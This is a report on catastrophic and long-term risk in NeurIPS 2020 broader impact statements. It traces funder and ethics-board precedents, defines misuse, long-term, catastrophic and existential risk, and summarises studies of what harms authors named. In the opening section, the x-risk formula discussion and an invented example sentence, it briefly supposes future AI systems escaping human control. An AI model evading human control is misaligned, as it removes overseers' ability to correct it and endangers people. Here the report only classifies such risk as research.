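# Catastrophic and long-term risk in NeurIPS broader impact statements

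## Impact statements before 2020 and the risks in question

In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) began requiring every submitted paper to include a "Broader Impact" section, or impact statement, on the work's possible good and bad effects on society. A year later it replaced the section with a checklist, which authors still fill in. The 2020 statements remain an unusual record because thousands of machine learning researchers had to write down, in the same months and for the same readers, what harm their work might do. Some people who study AI worry about harm on the largest scale, such as engineered pandemics, systems that escape human control, and even human extinction. It is hard to judge whether NeurIPS authors shared those worries without knowing what earlier rules had taught researchers to write about and what counts as a catastrophic danger.

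### The conference and its reach

NeurIPS is an annual conference and among the largest in machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from data. This December it will meet in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris (NeurIPS, 2026). Conferences in computing play much of the role that journals play in other sciences, and a paper at a leading conference counts as a full publication, including in hiring decisions. This year NeurIPS is also giving a place to 88 papers that journals have already accepted, so that their authors get more visibility.

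Authors submit papers to NeurIPS in May. Other researchers, usually with related interests, read each paper, score it and write comments, and the authors respond in a rebuttal. An area chair, a more senior researcher in charge of a batch of papers, then weighs the reviews and the rebuttal and recommends a decision. For 2026, NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) set the full-paper deadline at 6 May and the decision date at 24 September, about twenty weeks later.

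According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the main track received 21,575 valid submissions that year and accepted 5,290 of them, or 24.52%. In its fact sheet for the same meeting, NeurIPS (2025) counted 21,921 technical reviewers, 1,985 area chairs and 641 ethics reviewers, who examine papers that ordinary reviewers have flagged for ethical problems. When some authors asked why they could not respond to objections that area chairs had raised on their own, the programme chairs replied that a fair procedure would add weeks to the timetable and derail the planning of the conference. Reviewers would have to read any extra text within the same timetable.

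A NeurIPS submission requirement applies to rejected papers as well as accepted ones, and in 2025 about four papers were submitted for every one accepted. Many rejected papers go on to other conferences, often with much the same text, and many authors also review, so they encounter a new rule in both roles. The conference was smaller in 2020 but still large. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, collected 1,899 papers from that year's proceedings. NeurIPS also reaches people in companies and universities in many countries at once, while a funder or a university reaches only its own researchers.

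### What funders and ethics boards asked for

The phrase "broader impacts" was familiar to American scientists long before 2020. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency that funds much of the country's academic research, judges grant proposals on two criteria, intellectual merit and broader impacts. In 2002 it began requiring applicants to address each in a separate statement. NSF's *Broader Impacts* describes the second criterion as how the research benefits society. Reviewers consider the potential benefit, the plan's originality and soundness, the team's qualifications and the available resources. They do not have to consider what might go wrong if the research succeeds.

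Congress wrote the same one-sidedness into law. The seven goals in the U.S. Code's *§ 1862p–14* include economic competitiveness, public health and welfare, national defence, a stronger technical workforce and better scientific literacy, and all seven are goods to promote. An applicant could volunteer a danger, but Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, point out that funders' wording gives little reason to do so. (One experiment with nanoscience applicants, who had to list risks, is an exception.)

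The broader impacts criterion works unevenly even as a test of benefits. The National Science Board (2025), which sets NSF's policy, surveyed the agency's staff and reported that 96% found it clear how to assess intellectual merit, while 53% found it clear how to assess broader impacts. Only 5% gave broader impacts more weight than intellectual merit. The board's report recommended that NSF pursue a new name for the criterion, "Societal Benefits", which would describe it more accurately. Seger (2026), in *Washington Update*, dates the report to 17 December 2025 and describes it as the outcome of the first review of the criteria since 2011.

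NSF addresses some catastrophic hazards in other documents. According to R&D World's *NSF mandates immediate open access, disallows grant funds to pay for it*, the agency's 2026 draft rules bar funding for research that would lead to "dangerous gain of function", meaning work that makes infectious agents or toxins more dangerous. The draft does not cover research done purely on computers, which would include most machine learning.

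Ethics boards assess the risk of harm to research subjects. In the United States, an institutional review board must approve most research on human subjects before it starts, and can suspend the work later if subjects come to unexpected serious harm. The board weighs risks to the subjects against benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge. Under the Department of Health and Human Services' *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), it "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". If a laboratory trained a face recognition model on photographs of volunteers, the board would ask whether the volunteers consented and how the laboratory stored the pictures. It would not consider what a police force might later do with the model, or any larger disaster that might follow.

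Computing had less contact with these boards than medicine or psychology did, though that was changing by 2020 as more AI research involved people and their data. A few conferences run by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a major professional society in computing, also did their own ethics checks on submissions. Prunkl and colleagues describe a difficult case from 2015 at SIGCOMM, a computer networking conference. Researchers had measured internet censorship through the browsers of thousands of people around the world without their knowledge or consent. After long debate, the programme committee published the paper with a statement about the ethical controversy. The debate was still about direct effects, in this case on the people whose browsers the study used.

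### The 2018 proposal

The idea that NeurIPS took up came from *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021), which first appeared as a blog post in 2018. Hecht, Wilcox and their ten co-authors wrote it as part of the Future of Computing Academy, an ACM group that included many younger researchers. They complained that computing papers, grant proposals and press releases described only the benefits of a technology, and they compared this to doctors writing about a treatment's benefits but never its side effects.

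They proposed that reviewers use their power to insist that a paper or proposal rigorously consider all "reasonable" broader impacts, both negative and positive, and to expect evidence for them from earlier research or reputable journalism. Authors could do this in a short section near the end of the paper. Their plan explicitly built on the NSF requirement, but reviewers would now demand the negative impacts too.

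Hecht and colleagues thought that researchers should have to disclose the harms of their work, but that conferences should still publish a paper that everyone agrees will do more harm than good. If a researcher produced such work habitually, the profession should hold it against them, much as it does plagiarism. They were stricter about grants, since taxpayers should not have to pay for research that hurts them. They also thought reviewers should reject a paper that left out its downsides, such as a hypothetical study that predicts illness from people's online behaviour without dealing with privacy and discrimination.

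Hecht and colleagues suggested press coverage as a first threshold for what counts as "reasonable". If the media have reported significantly on a negative impact relevant to a paper, its authors should address it. This test is generous and easy to apply, but it ties an author's duty to what journalists happen to be covering. Hecht and colleagues also answered the objection that nobody can foresee how people will use a technology. They replied that researchers already make confident predictions about the good their work will do, and that many bad uses are predictable too; the effect of driverless cars on jobs, for example, was obvious years ahead. That reply is fair for uses close at hand, but weaker for dangers that depend on machines nobody has built.

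The proposal's examples are mostly issues that were in the news in 2018: lost jobs, eroded privacy, low pay for online piecework, the energy use of blockchains, addictive design, and fake audio and video that might threaten democracy. According to the proposal, automation may disrupt the careers of hundreds of millions of people, and the misuse of health data could put millions of lives at risk through unequal insurance. It does not mention weapons, loss of control over AI or human extinction, but an author who followed it to the letter could still have raised them.

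Williams and Gilbert (2019) expressed doubts about the proposal in *Cyborg perspectives on computing research reform*. *Nature* and the *New Yorker* covered it, but a columnist in ACM's own magazine, *Communications of the ACM*, thought that ACM had given it too little prominence, and noted that ACM had since disbanded the academy behind it. Nanayakkara and colleagues observe that NeurIPS's 2020 rule mirrored the proposal and that the conference's web page linked to it.

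The table compares these arrangements with the NeurIPS rule. It follows a comparison by Prunkl and colleagues and adds the 2018 proposal. Direct effects come from the research process itself, such as effects on the people studied, while downstream effects come later, from what others do with the results.

| Arrangement | Research covered | Kind of impact | Good or bad | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
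| NSF's broader impacts criterion | All grant proposals | Direct and downstream | Mainly good | Before the research |
| Ethics boards | Research on human subjects | Direct only | Both | Before the research, with power to suspend it |
| Some ACM conferences | Varies; mostly studies of users or their data | Direct only | Both | After the research |
| Hecht and colleagues' proposal | All computing papers and grant proposals | Direct and downstream | Both, with the stress on bad | Before for proposals, after for papers |
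| NeurIPS rule of 2020 | All but very theoretical papers | Direct and downstream | Both | After the research |

Before 2020, a machine learning researcher could have had a long career without any reviewer asking about the downstream harm of their work. The researchers who faced the NeurIPS rule had practice in describing benefits, and some had practice in protecting research subjects. Because the rule applied at submission, they wrote their impact statements after the experiments were over.

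### Four kinds of risk

Misuse at scale is deliberate harmful use that could affect very many people, such as mass disinformation or biological weapons. Long-term risk is danger from future AI systems more capable than the one a paper describes. Despite the name, such systems may be only a year away. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm to very many people or a whole society at once, whether through misuse, accident or loss of control. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential.

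These terms overlap because they classify risks by different features. Misuse is defined by who causes the harm, long-term risk by which system causes it, and catastrophic and existential risk by how severe it is. Every existential risk is also catastrophic. A terrorist who uses today's software to spread a disease poses a catastrophic risk that is not long-term. A future system might cause only minor trouble, which would be a long-term risk but not a catastrophic one. Misuse at scale is usually a catastrophic risk, but spam can reach a hundred million people and do little harm to any of them.

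The line between catastrophic and existential risk can look like a mere difference of size. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, explain why they treat it as a difference in kind. They borrow a formula from safety engineering:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability / Ability to cope

The multiplication signs only indicate that the factors interact. For a chemical plant, a less poisonous chemical reduces the hazard, a remote site reduces exposure, and protective clothing reduces the workers' vulnerability. The last term, ability to cope, stands for recovery after an accident. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that if people lose control of a powerful AI system, their ability to cope may be zero, in which case the risk would have no upper limit.

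Hendrycks and Mazeika make a similar point about reliability, which engineers count in "nines". An event with probability of success *p* has *k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*) nines, so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. With most hazards, a system eventually becomes reliable enough, but they see no such point for existential risk, because an existential failure can happen only once. On a simple model in which the disaster strikes at random at a constant rate, each additional nine makes it ten times less likely and the expected lifetime of civilisation ten times longer. An author who accepts this reasoning has grounds to mention even a tiny chance of extinction, while one who thinks the job is to report likely consequences does not. Hecht and colleagues' word "reasonable" is closer to the second view. Hendrycks and Mazeika noted in 2022 that people often consider existential risk from AI improbable,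 with some estimates in single-digit percentages over the next century.

### Four invented sentences

None of the sentences below comes from a real paper. They show where the lines fall and where they blur.

"Our classifier may turn down loan applicants from some ethnic groups more often than others" directly describes an existing system that makes unfair mistakes. The harm involves no misuse and belongs to none of the four kinds of risk. If the statement had added that every bank in the country might adopt the same classifier, the harm could reach millions of people, and readers would have to decide whether it was severe and sudden enough to call catastrophic. Most would probably still classify it as bias.

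The sentence "Malicious actors could use our method to produce fake videos of candidates shortly before an election" describes misuse at scale, of a kind Hecht and colleagues had in mind. It is not a long-term risk, because the paper's method is already enough to cause the harm. Whether it is catastrophic depends on what the authors expect to follow. A few fooled voters would not be a catastrophe, but an election decided by a forgery might harm a whole society at once, and the sentence does not predict that. Hendrycks and Mazeika's list of hazards that contribute to existential risk includes a flood of misinformation that leaves humanity less able to reason. Disinformation can therefore appear both in an ordinary list of harms and in an account of how civilisation fails, and counting the statements that mention it does not distinguish the two.

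The sentence "Someone could use our model to help design a dangerous pathogen" describes both misuse at scale and a catastrophic risk, because a pathogen can spread far beyond its first victims. The risk is not long-term, because it comes from the model in the paper. It would be existential only if the authors thought the outbreak could kill everyone or leave survivors unable to rebuild, and readers should not assume that they did. The concern had some basis by 2022, when Hendrycks and Mazeika cited work in which machine learning for drug discovery had pushed the boundaries of chemical weapons.

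A sentence such as "Techniques like ours may one day contribute to systems that people can no longer control" describes a long-term risk that could arise without anyone intending harm. Loss of control over a capable system fits the definition of catastrophic risk, at least if the system can do serious damage, which the sentence implies but does not state. Hendrycks and Mazeika would probably also count the risk as existential, given their views on the ability to cope, but someone who counts only explicit mentions of extinction would not. Two readers could therefore report different numbers for the same impact statements, and the difference would be largest for the vague, single-sentence remarks that authors tend to write when they are short of space and time.

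## How the 2020 requirement was worded and enforced

NeurIPS announced the impact statement in February 2020 and explained it in a call for papers, a blog post, a formatting template, a frequently asked questions (FAQ) page and reviewer guidelines. These documents differed on what authors were asked to include and allowed to omit, and some of the differences affected how natural it was to write about a catastrophe.

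### The wording

NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020) lists the requirement as the fifth of eight changes to the reviewing process. The programme chairs required all authors to include "a statement of the potential broader impact of their work", covering "its ethical aspects and future societal consequences". Authors were to "take care to discuss both positive and negative outcomes". The chairs' stated reason was "to provide a balanced perspective". The statement did not count towards the eight-page limit.

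The blog post announcing the rule had been blunter than the call. According to Prunkl and colleagues, the organisers wrote that the field's growing influence made it necessary to consider "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure" as well as beneficial applications. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, 2020) quotes this phrase, rather than the wording of the call, as what NeurIPS had requested.

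The template allowed authors to declare the section not applicable: "If authors believe this is not applicable to them, authors can simply state this" (quoted in Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021, *AI Ethics Statements*). In its FAQ for authors, NeurIPS (2020) confirmed that every submission needed the section, but authors could write that the discussion did not apply if their work was "very theoretical" or so general that they foresaw no particular application. For other papers, NeurIPS suggested three phrases to complete, covering the benefits, the negative consequences and what might happen if the system failed.

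The table below rates each piece of wording by whether it invited, permitted or discouraged writing about the two broadest kinds of risk. Some ratings could reasonably be one step higher or lower.

| Where it appeared | Wording | Catastrophic risk | Long-term risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for papers | "future societal consequences" | Permitted | Permitted |
| Announcement | "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure" | Invited | Permitted |
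| Template | "authors can simply state this" (that it does not apply) | Permitted, but silence was easy | Permitted, but silence was easy |
| FAQ, exemption | "general enough that there is no particular application foreseen" | Permitted, but silence was easy | Discouraged |
| FAQ, phrase to complete | "failure of the system which could cause..." | Invited | Permitted |
| Call for papers, grounds for rejection | "a primary purpose of harm or injury" | Discouraged | No clear effect |

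The call set no time limit on "future" consequences, and "potential" was a lower bar than "reasonable", the word Hecht and colleagues had used in 2018. An author could have written about human extinction without breaking any instruction. However, the words "of their work" tied each consequence to a single paper. Long-term risk, if it is real, comes from the accumulated work of many groups over many years, and one paper's share of it may be tiny and impossible to trace. The request for balance did not direct attention to severe risks either, since a statement with one benefit and one harm was balanced however large the harm was.

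The blog post's mention of "nefarious uses" and "failure" is the closest the organisers came to asking about disasters. "Nefarious uses" covers misuse, and "failure" covers accidents. Loss of control fits less neatly, since many people who worry about it expect the harm to come from a system that pursues its goal very competently. The wording also doesn't specify scale, so it applies to the failure of a spam filter as well as to the failure of software that runs a power grid.

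The exemption in the FAQ matters most for long-term risk. It assumes that harm comes from applications, so an author who cannot name an application has no harm to discuss. That is sensible for a theorem about how fast an algorithm converges. But a general method for making learning systems more capable may have no particular application because it has so many, and people who worry about future systems have such methods in mind. Ashurst and colleagues collected 1,898 accepted papers, of which 283 (15%) had "Applications" as their main subject area. They add that many papers in areas such as deep learning and reinforcement learning deal with general-purpose techniques. A large share of authors could therefore have credibly claimed the exemption, although only about a tenth opted out.

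The exemption is also hard to reconcile with another instruction in the same year's call. The chairs wanted papers on new algorithms to illustrate how the algorithm "might eventually materialize into a machine learning application". Authors who had done so could hardly claim that they foresaw no application.

Two smaller features of the call favoured discussion of catastrophic and long-term risk. The chairs listed "AI Safety" as a topic for papers, next to fairness, accountability and privacy, so safety was clearly an accepted area of research. The label ranges from stopping a robot from knocking over a vase to keeping control of a system more intelligent than its makers, so its inclusion is limited evidence of interest in catastrophic risk. The chairs also welcomed papers on COVID-19. Authors were writing their statements in the first months of the pandemic, when a worldwide disaster was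 easy to imagine, though the chairs mentioned the disease only as a problem that machine learning might help to solve.

### What reviewers did with the statements

NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020) put two questions about ethics near the end of the review form, after the overall score. Question 11 asked whether the authors had "adequately addressed the broader impact of their work", and reviewers could answer yes, no or only partially. The guidelines repeated the call's sentence about positive and negative outcomes but set no standard for "adequate". One reviewer could have marked down a paper on autonomous agents on this question for not mentioning loss of control, and another could have marked down a paper for including what looked like science fiction. Each reviewer had four to six papers and less than three weeks in July.

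Question 12 asked reviewers whether the submission raised ethical concerns, such as work that might "create or reinforce unfair bias" or work whose primary purpose is harm or injury. The second example excludes nearly all large-scale misuse, because a language model that can write propaganda, or a chemistry model that can propose poisons, has some other primary purpose. The examples were not meant to be exhaustive, so a reviewer could still have flagged such a paper. Reviewers were instructed to keep their score independent of the answer. If the area chair shared the concern, the paper could go to reviewers with expertise in both ethics and machine learning.

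After the decisions, the chairs published the results of the requirement, which *The NeurIPS 2020 broader impacts experiment* (Hullman, 2020) quotes at length. About 9% of submissions had no impact section, and most of the rest had one of about 100 words. NeurIPS rejected no paper for lacking the section, but it required accepted papers to include one in their final version.

For the ethics review, the chairs appointed an ethics adviser and recruited 22 ethics reviewers, who received only the thirteen flagged papers that also had strong technical reviews. NeurIPS rejected four of these on ethical grounds and accepted seven on conditions. The conditions for some of the seven were to thoroughly revise the impact section and discuss risks and mitigations more clearly, while others required changes such as removing a problematic dataset. The chairs' figures don't account for the remaining two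 papers, which presumably passed without conditions.

Prunkl and colleagues put the number of submissions at over 11,000, so the ethics reviewers saw about one paper in 850. That ratio is a fair measure of how rarely an ethical concern could change a decision, but it understates how often ordinary reviewers were worried, because a flagged paper with weak technical reviews never reached the ethics reviewers. The chairs gave "undue risk of harm" and bias caused by improper use of data as examples of concerns. The remedy of removing datasets suggests that at least some concerns were about what authors had already done, not distant consequences.

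### Rejection on ethical grounds

The official statements seem to contradict each other on whether NeurIPS could reject a paper on ethical grounds alone. In the call, the chairs wrote that they might reject a submission for ethical considerations "regardless of scientific quality or contribution". In the FAQ, NeurIPS answered "No" when asked whether it could reject a submission solely on the basis of the impact section. In VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact and financial conflicts* (2020), Michael Littman, the conference's communications chair, said that reviewers and area chairs would judge papers "on the basis of technical contributions only", but that a flagged paper would also need a positive assessment from the ethics reviewers.

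The rules are mostly consistent if NeurIPS could reject a paper for the research itself but not for how well it described the effects of that research. The results fit this reading, since NeurIPS rejected four papers on ethical grounds and none for a missing impact statement.

Some of the conflict remains. According to VentureBeat's February report, Littman also said that the statements would appear only in the final versions of papers, so that they would not reveal who the authors were. That would have kept them from reviewers, but the FAQ told authors to include the section "in the submission for review", and the review form had a question about it. The conditional acceptances are also difficult to reconcile, because authors who refused to improve an impact section when that was the condition could presumably have lost their place because of that section alone.

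Hullman pointed out that a candid impact statement could still lead to a paper's rejection. A reviewer who saw nothing wrong with the paper might learn of a danger from the statement and flag the paper, and the ethics reviewers might then reject it. NeurIPS would have kept its promise, since the objection would be to the research and not the statement. She concluded that an author with private knowledge of a danger would be slightly safer keeping quiet, because silence could not make the outcome any worse.

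Her argument is strongest for misuse at scale. An author who realises that a method could help someone make a toxin has private knowledge, and a worried reviewer would flag a specific admission of it. The risk to the author was small, since the whole conference had only four rejections on ethical grounds, but a frank statement didn't raise the paper's score either, so the author had little reason to take that risk. The argument is much weaker for general remarks about future AI systems, because an ethics reviewer seems unlikely to reject a paper for adding a little to progress in machine learning. The main obstacle to such remarks in the reviewing process was that no one would reward them.

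### The two unofficial guides

NeurIPS referred authors to three outside texts and one example for help with the writing. Two of the texts were the 2018 proposal and a newer blog post by its first author, Brent Hecht. The third was a post from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in Oxford. The example was an ethics section in a paper by Gillick and colleagues. Ashurst and colleagues counted 191 words in it, and the statements that NeurIPS published in 2020 averaged 169, so authors seem to have taken one paragraph as the norm.

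Hecht's post also advised reviewers. Hullman quotes him as saying that they should not judge a submission for its impacts, but should evaluate "the *rigor with which they disclose their impacts*". He also recommended a "big tent" approach while standards were still forming, which would allow statements about extinction. The rigour criterion, however, favours harms on which there is already research to cite, so a one-paragraph remark about machines that do not exist yet will usually look less rigorous than one about biased training data. The 2018 proposal, with its threshold of press coverage, also favoured harms that were already recognised.

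Seven researchers, several of them from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote the second guide, *A Guide to Writing the NeurIPS Impact Statement* (Ashurst, Anderljung et al., 2020). The institute, which closed in 2024, was one of the few academic centres to make existential risk a main subject, and it listed the guide among its publications. One might therefore expect the guide to have brought extreme risks into the statements.

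The affiliation is weak evidence for that. In its summary of the guide, the Centre called the guide "unofficial" and expressed a modest hope that assessing impact would in time improve the field's expertise in governing technology and help it build ties with other researchers and policymakers. Five of the guide's seven writers also wrote the article by Prunkl and colleagues, all under the institute's name. That article, their main published analysis of the NeurIPS rule, discusses the rule's purposes, benefits and dangers at length but never mentions catastrophic or existential risk, even though the institute was devoted to existential risk. It lists being "overly speculative" among the ways statements might go wrong, and harms from systems that nobody has built are especially open to that criticism. The article's writers may simply have thought that a rule for thousands of researchers needed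 wide support.

The same article describes a precedent, a British pilot study in which applicants for nanoscience grants had to list any potential environmental, health, societal or other impacts of their work, along with ethical concerns. Very few wrote about environmental impacts, and none wrote about future effects on society. Most listed fairly minor risks, such as laboratory safety. In interviews, applicants said that they had lacked guidance and felt "out of their depth", while those who looked further had brought in specialists from other disciplines. This was a single small study in a different field, and the applicants were seeking funding. Still, it suggests that researchers who are asked an open question about risk tend to list the risks closest to their own daily work, and the NeurIPS question was more open than the British one.

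### Early reactions

The first public arguments were about whether the rule was worth having. Roger Grosse, a Toronto machine learning researcher, complained to VentureBeat that it would "lead to trivialization of important issues" and suggested that the conference's corporate sponsors publish their own impact statements. Joe Redmon, co-creator of a widely used object detection system, replied to the argument that such questions belong to specialists. He had given up computer vision research because of the dangerous effects it might have, and he thought almost no face recognition work would be published if researchers took its impact seriously. Deborah Raji, then a fellow at the AI Now Institute in New York, called the rule a step in the right direction. She linked it to recent papers of doubtful ethics, including one on a program that generates comments and could spread misinformation online.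 She said of the widespread unease among researchers, "In my education, we weren't really given a vocabulary around any of this."

Littman did not claim to know what good statements would look like. He expected norms to form over several conferences and to change "with the concerns of the society more broadly". The organisers of the 2019 meeting had suggested that authors might have to report the carbon footprint of their models. Littman said the 2020 call contained no such rule because many papers are conceptual and need little computing.

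In *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*, Ofer (2020) posted the wording on LessWrong, a forum where members often discuss existential risk from AI. Only five people commented. Gordon Seidoh Worley saw a small win. He expected many poor statements, but thought the habit might over time make safety work "more accepted as valuable", and that at worst some papers would carry extra padding. David Kristoffersson liked the idea but warned that, without guidance on how to analyse societal effects, people would "think of wildly different things". Another commenter predicted that Goodhart's law would apply, meaning that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it, and another dismissed the rule as "wokeness gone wild". Wei Dai asked whether such "wokeness" might be a stepping stone to some better morality or would do a lot of damage before it collapsed.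 None of the five suggested using the statements to discuss extinction, though five short comments are weak evidence of what the wider community thought.

By the time the conference ended in December, Hullman had heard the rule's advocates fairly consistently call it an "experiment". She does not publish at NeurIPS, and she tried to work out what the experiment was for. She found four aims: to give researchers practice in reflecting on ethics, to make papers less rosy, to help authors spot further research that could reduce harm, and to gather data on how researchers respond to a prompt about ethics. Finding the most serious dangers was not among them. She accepted "experiment" as an honest description but thought it a poor way to win trust, because authors could not tell whether reflection was valuable in itself or was a means for others to decide which technologies to pursue. The size of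 a harm matters a great deal if the statements inform those decisions, but almost any harm will do if the purpose is reflection itself.

*Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research* (Ashurst, Campbell and colleagues, 2020) describes a day-long workshop on the rule that NeurIPS hosted on 12 December. The workshop's five organisers included Raji and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist well known for warning that people could lose control of advanced AI. They placed the new rule in the context of "a larger reckoning with the role of AI in perpetuating injustice". They reported that some people praised the rule because they thought it would help protect vulnerable populations, while others had doubts because they thought AI researchers lacked the expertise to judge the effects of their work. The workshop also invited papers on practical ways of "anticipating future risks", a phrase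 broad enough to cover any of the risks discussed here.

The programme leaned towards present harms. Rosie Campbell, another organiser, lists the speakers and papers in a report for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit (Campbell 2021, in *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research*). Panels covered ethics in peer review, harms from AI research, controversial applications, and the responsible publication of language research. The 15 accepted papers included work on fairness in India, datasets of people, AI in poor regions and the auditing of government systems, and none had a title about catastrophe or loss of control. One was by Boyarskaya and colleagues, who saw failure of imagination as the main difficulty in anticipating risk and looked to research on bias, fairness and transparency for help. Titles are a rough guide to nine hours of discussion, and a panel on strategies for anticipating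 and mitigating risks could have covered any kind of risk. Russell was scheduled to give fifteen minutes of closing remarks.

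## What harms the 2020 statements named

A few researchers began reading the impact statements before the conference opened, and larger studies followed once NeurIPS had published the accepted papers. None of them set out to look for catastrophic risks. They recorded which subjects authors chose when they could write about any consequence, and those choices are the best available evidence of how often authors raised such risks. A baseline from papers whose authors had not been asked about harm makes this evidence easier to judge.

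### Influential papers before the rule

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) examined 100 highly cited papers published at the machine learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Six researchers read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and annotated more than 3,500 sentences by hand. They also graded how each paper addressed negative impacts on a four-step scale: no mention, a bare mention, a discussion, or a treatment that deepened the reader's understanding of the harm.

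Of the 100 papers, 98 did not refer to any negative impact. One paper mentioned a negative impact, another discussed one, and none received the highest grade. Forty percent of the papers had two annotators, who agreed well on this question, with a weighted kappa of 0.79 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

The papers that did not mention harms included some on identifying people in images, swapping faces and synthesising video, although other researchers had already studied the harms of those techniques. The two papers that did mention harms discussed them mostly in abstract terms. Birhane and colleagues give the example of authors who acknowledge "possible unwanted social biases" without assessing the biases in their own model. Authors also wrote little about benefits. They mentioned no societal need that the work might meet in 68% of the papers, and rigorously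 justified a connection to one in only 4%.

This baseline covers only highly cited papers, and citations may favour some kinds of work. The method would also have missed a discussion of harm in the middle of a paper or in an appendix. But the result is so lopsided that a moderate error would hardly change it. The result also limits what anyone can infer from the absence of any mention of extinction in papers from before 2020. Authors who left out the well-known harms of face recognition were leaving out nearly all harms, not distant ones in particular.

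### Themes in 300 statements

Nanayakkara and colleagues did a thematic analysis of 300 of the 2020 statements, about one in six of those in the proceedings. They read the statements in random order, marked the ideas that recurred and grouped them into themes. Some themes describe how authors wrote, such as whether the consequences were good or bad, how specific they were and how uncertain the authors seemed. Others cover the areas the consequences would affect or what authors recommended for reducing harm.

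The table below lists the main impact themes. The numbers of statements are calculated from the percentages. The last column, which is not from the study, gives an example of a large-scale danger that an author could have described under each theme.

| Theme | Share of the 300 | Statements | A large-scale danger that could fall under it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% | 90 | Cheaper training that speeds up progress towards dangerous systems |
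| Bias | 24% | 72 | The same unfair system in use across a whole country |
| Robustness and reliability | 21.3% | 64 | Failure of software that runs a power grid |
| Privacy | 19.3% | 58 | Surveillance of an entire population |
| Environment | 10% | 30 | A contribution to climate change |
| Interpretability | 10% | 30 | Loss of control over a system that nobody understands |
| Labour | 6.3% | 19 | Mass unemployment |
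| Media and misinformation | 6% | 18 | Disinformation that decides an election |

The shares add up to about 127% because many statements contained more than one theme. They count every statement that touched on an area, whether it described a benefit or a harm. Efficiency, the most common theme, is usually a benefit in machine learning, because an efficient method needs less data, time or computing power. The bias theme covers claims to reduce bias as well as fears of making it worse, so at most 24% of statements warned about bias. The same caution applies to the rest of the table.

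Most of these subjects were familiar by 2020. Researchers had published on bias, privacy and reliability for years, and journalists had covered bias and privacy widely. An author who followed the 2018 proposal, including its test of whether the media had reported on a harm, would have arrived at a similar list. An ordinary machine learning researcher would already have read about these problems in other papers, though they can still be serious, since a biased system can ruin lives.

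The last column of the table shows a problem with using these themes to measure catastrophic risk. The themes group harms by subject regardless of size, so a coder could reasonably have put a warning about a continent-wide blackout under robustness, along with a remark about a classifier that makes mistakes in bad weather.

The findings on timing bear more directly on the largest dangers. Only 10.3% of the statements, about 31, mentioned when consequences might arrive, and their authors rarely went further than whether the effects would be immediate. An author could describe a more capable future system without giving a date, but one who had thought seriously about such systems would probably have written something about when they might exist. Ashurst and colleagues noticed a similar limit in one paper, whose authors considered only impacts within about the next six months.

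Nanayakkara and colleagues also identified misuse by malicious actors as a theme in the statements, but they did not report how many statements mentioned it. This is an unfortunate gap for anyone interested in misuse at scale, because the number would have set an upper limit on how many statements discussed it. They did count advice on safe use, which appeared in 20.7% of statements, or about 62, but such advice helps careful engineers and doesn't stop someone who wants to cause harm.

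### Word counts for all the statements

Ashurst and colleagues gave up close reading to cover every paper. They extracted the impact statements from all 1,898 papers still in the proceedings (NeurIPS had removed one), added each paper's subject area and author affiliations, and published the dataset.

They first counted how many authors had declined to write a statement. They assumed that anyone who wrote more than 60 words had made an attempt, and they read the other 361 statements. They classified 185 of the 1,898 statements (10%) as opt-outs, including 45 of the 74 they found ambiguous. Counting none of the ambiguous statements as opt-outs would have given a total of 140 (7%), and counting all of them would have given 214 (11%). One ambiguous author wrote only that the method "brings risk", which is too vague to show whether the author had catastrophic risk in mind.

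The opt-out rate varied widely by subject. It was 25% in Theory and 24% in Optimization, the study of finding the best solution to a mathematical problem, but 2% in Applications and 1% in Social Aspects of Machine Learning. Theory and Optimization together accounted for about 17% of the papers but roughly 40% of the opt-outs. The rate differed little between companies and universities. Even in Theory, where NeurIPS had explicitly allowed authors to skip the discussion, three quarters wrote something.

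Opting out therefore cannot explain much of the lack of discussion of catastrophic risk, because 1,713 papers had a statement. Lack of room might explain more, since the median statement was only 138 words, about six sentences. A few very long statements raised the average to 169. The shortest was "Not applicable", and the longest, for OpenAI's language model GPT-3, had 4,337 words, about 1.4% of all the text in the dataset. Even without it, statements in language papers averaged 223 words, compared with 166 in computer vision, a field that includes face recognition.

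Next, Ashurst and colleagues listed the most frequent words. Most were technical, such as "learning" (2,516 uses) and "data" (1,941), so they picked out those that seemed related to social effects or areas of application. The table gives seven of these. The third column gives the largest share of statements that could contain the word, which is the true share only if no statement used it more than once. The last column lists ordinary meanings unrelated to large-scale danger.

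| Word | Uses | Highest possible share of statements | Other likely meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| privacy | 403 | 21% | A method that protects personal data |
| future | 398 | 21% | "Future work" on the same method |
| risk | 254 | 13% | A technical term for a model's average error |
| autonomous | 240 | 13% | Driverless cars |
| safety | 202 | 11% | Road safety, or people working near robots |
| malicious | 113 | 6% | An attacker who tricks a spam filter |
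| surveillance | 79 | 4% | Tracking the spread of a disease |

Of the frequent words, "safety" seems the most likely to refer to keeping control of AI, but the statements also often used "robots", "medical" and "autonomous", which suggests a more ordinary meaning. People writing about robots or medical devices usually use "safety" to mean not injuring anyone nearby. Ashurst and colleagues list safety among the well-established topics, along with privacy, fairness and robustness, without separating these meanings.

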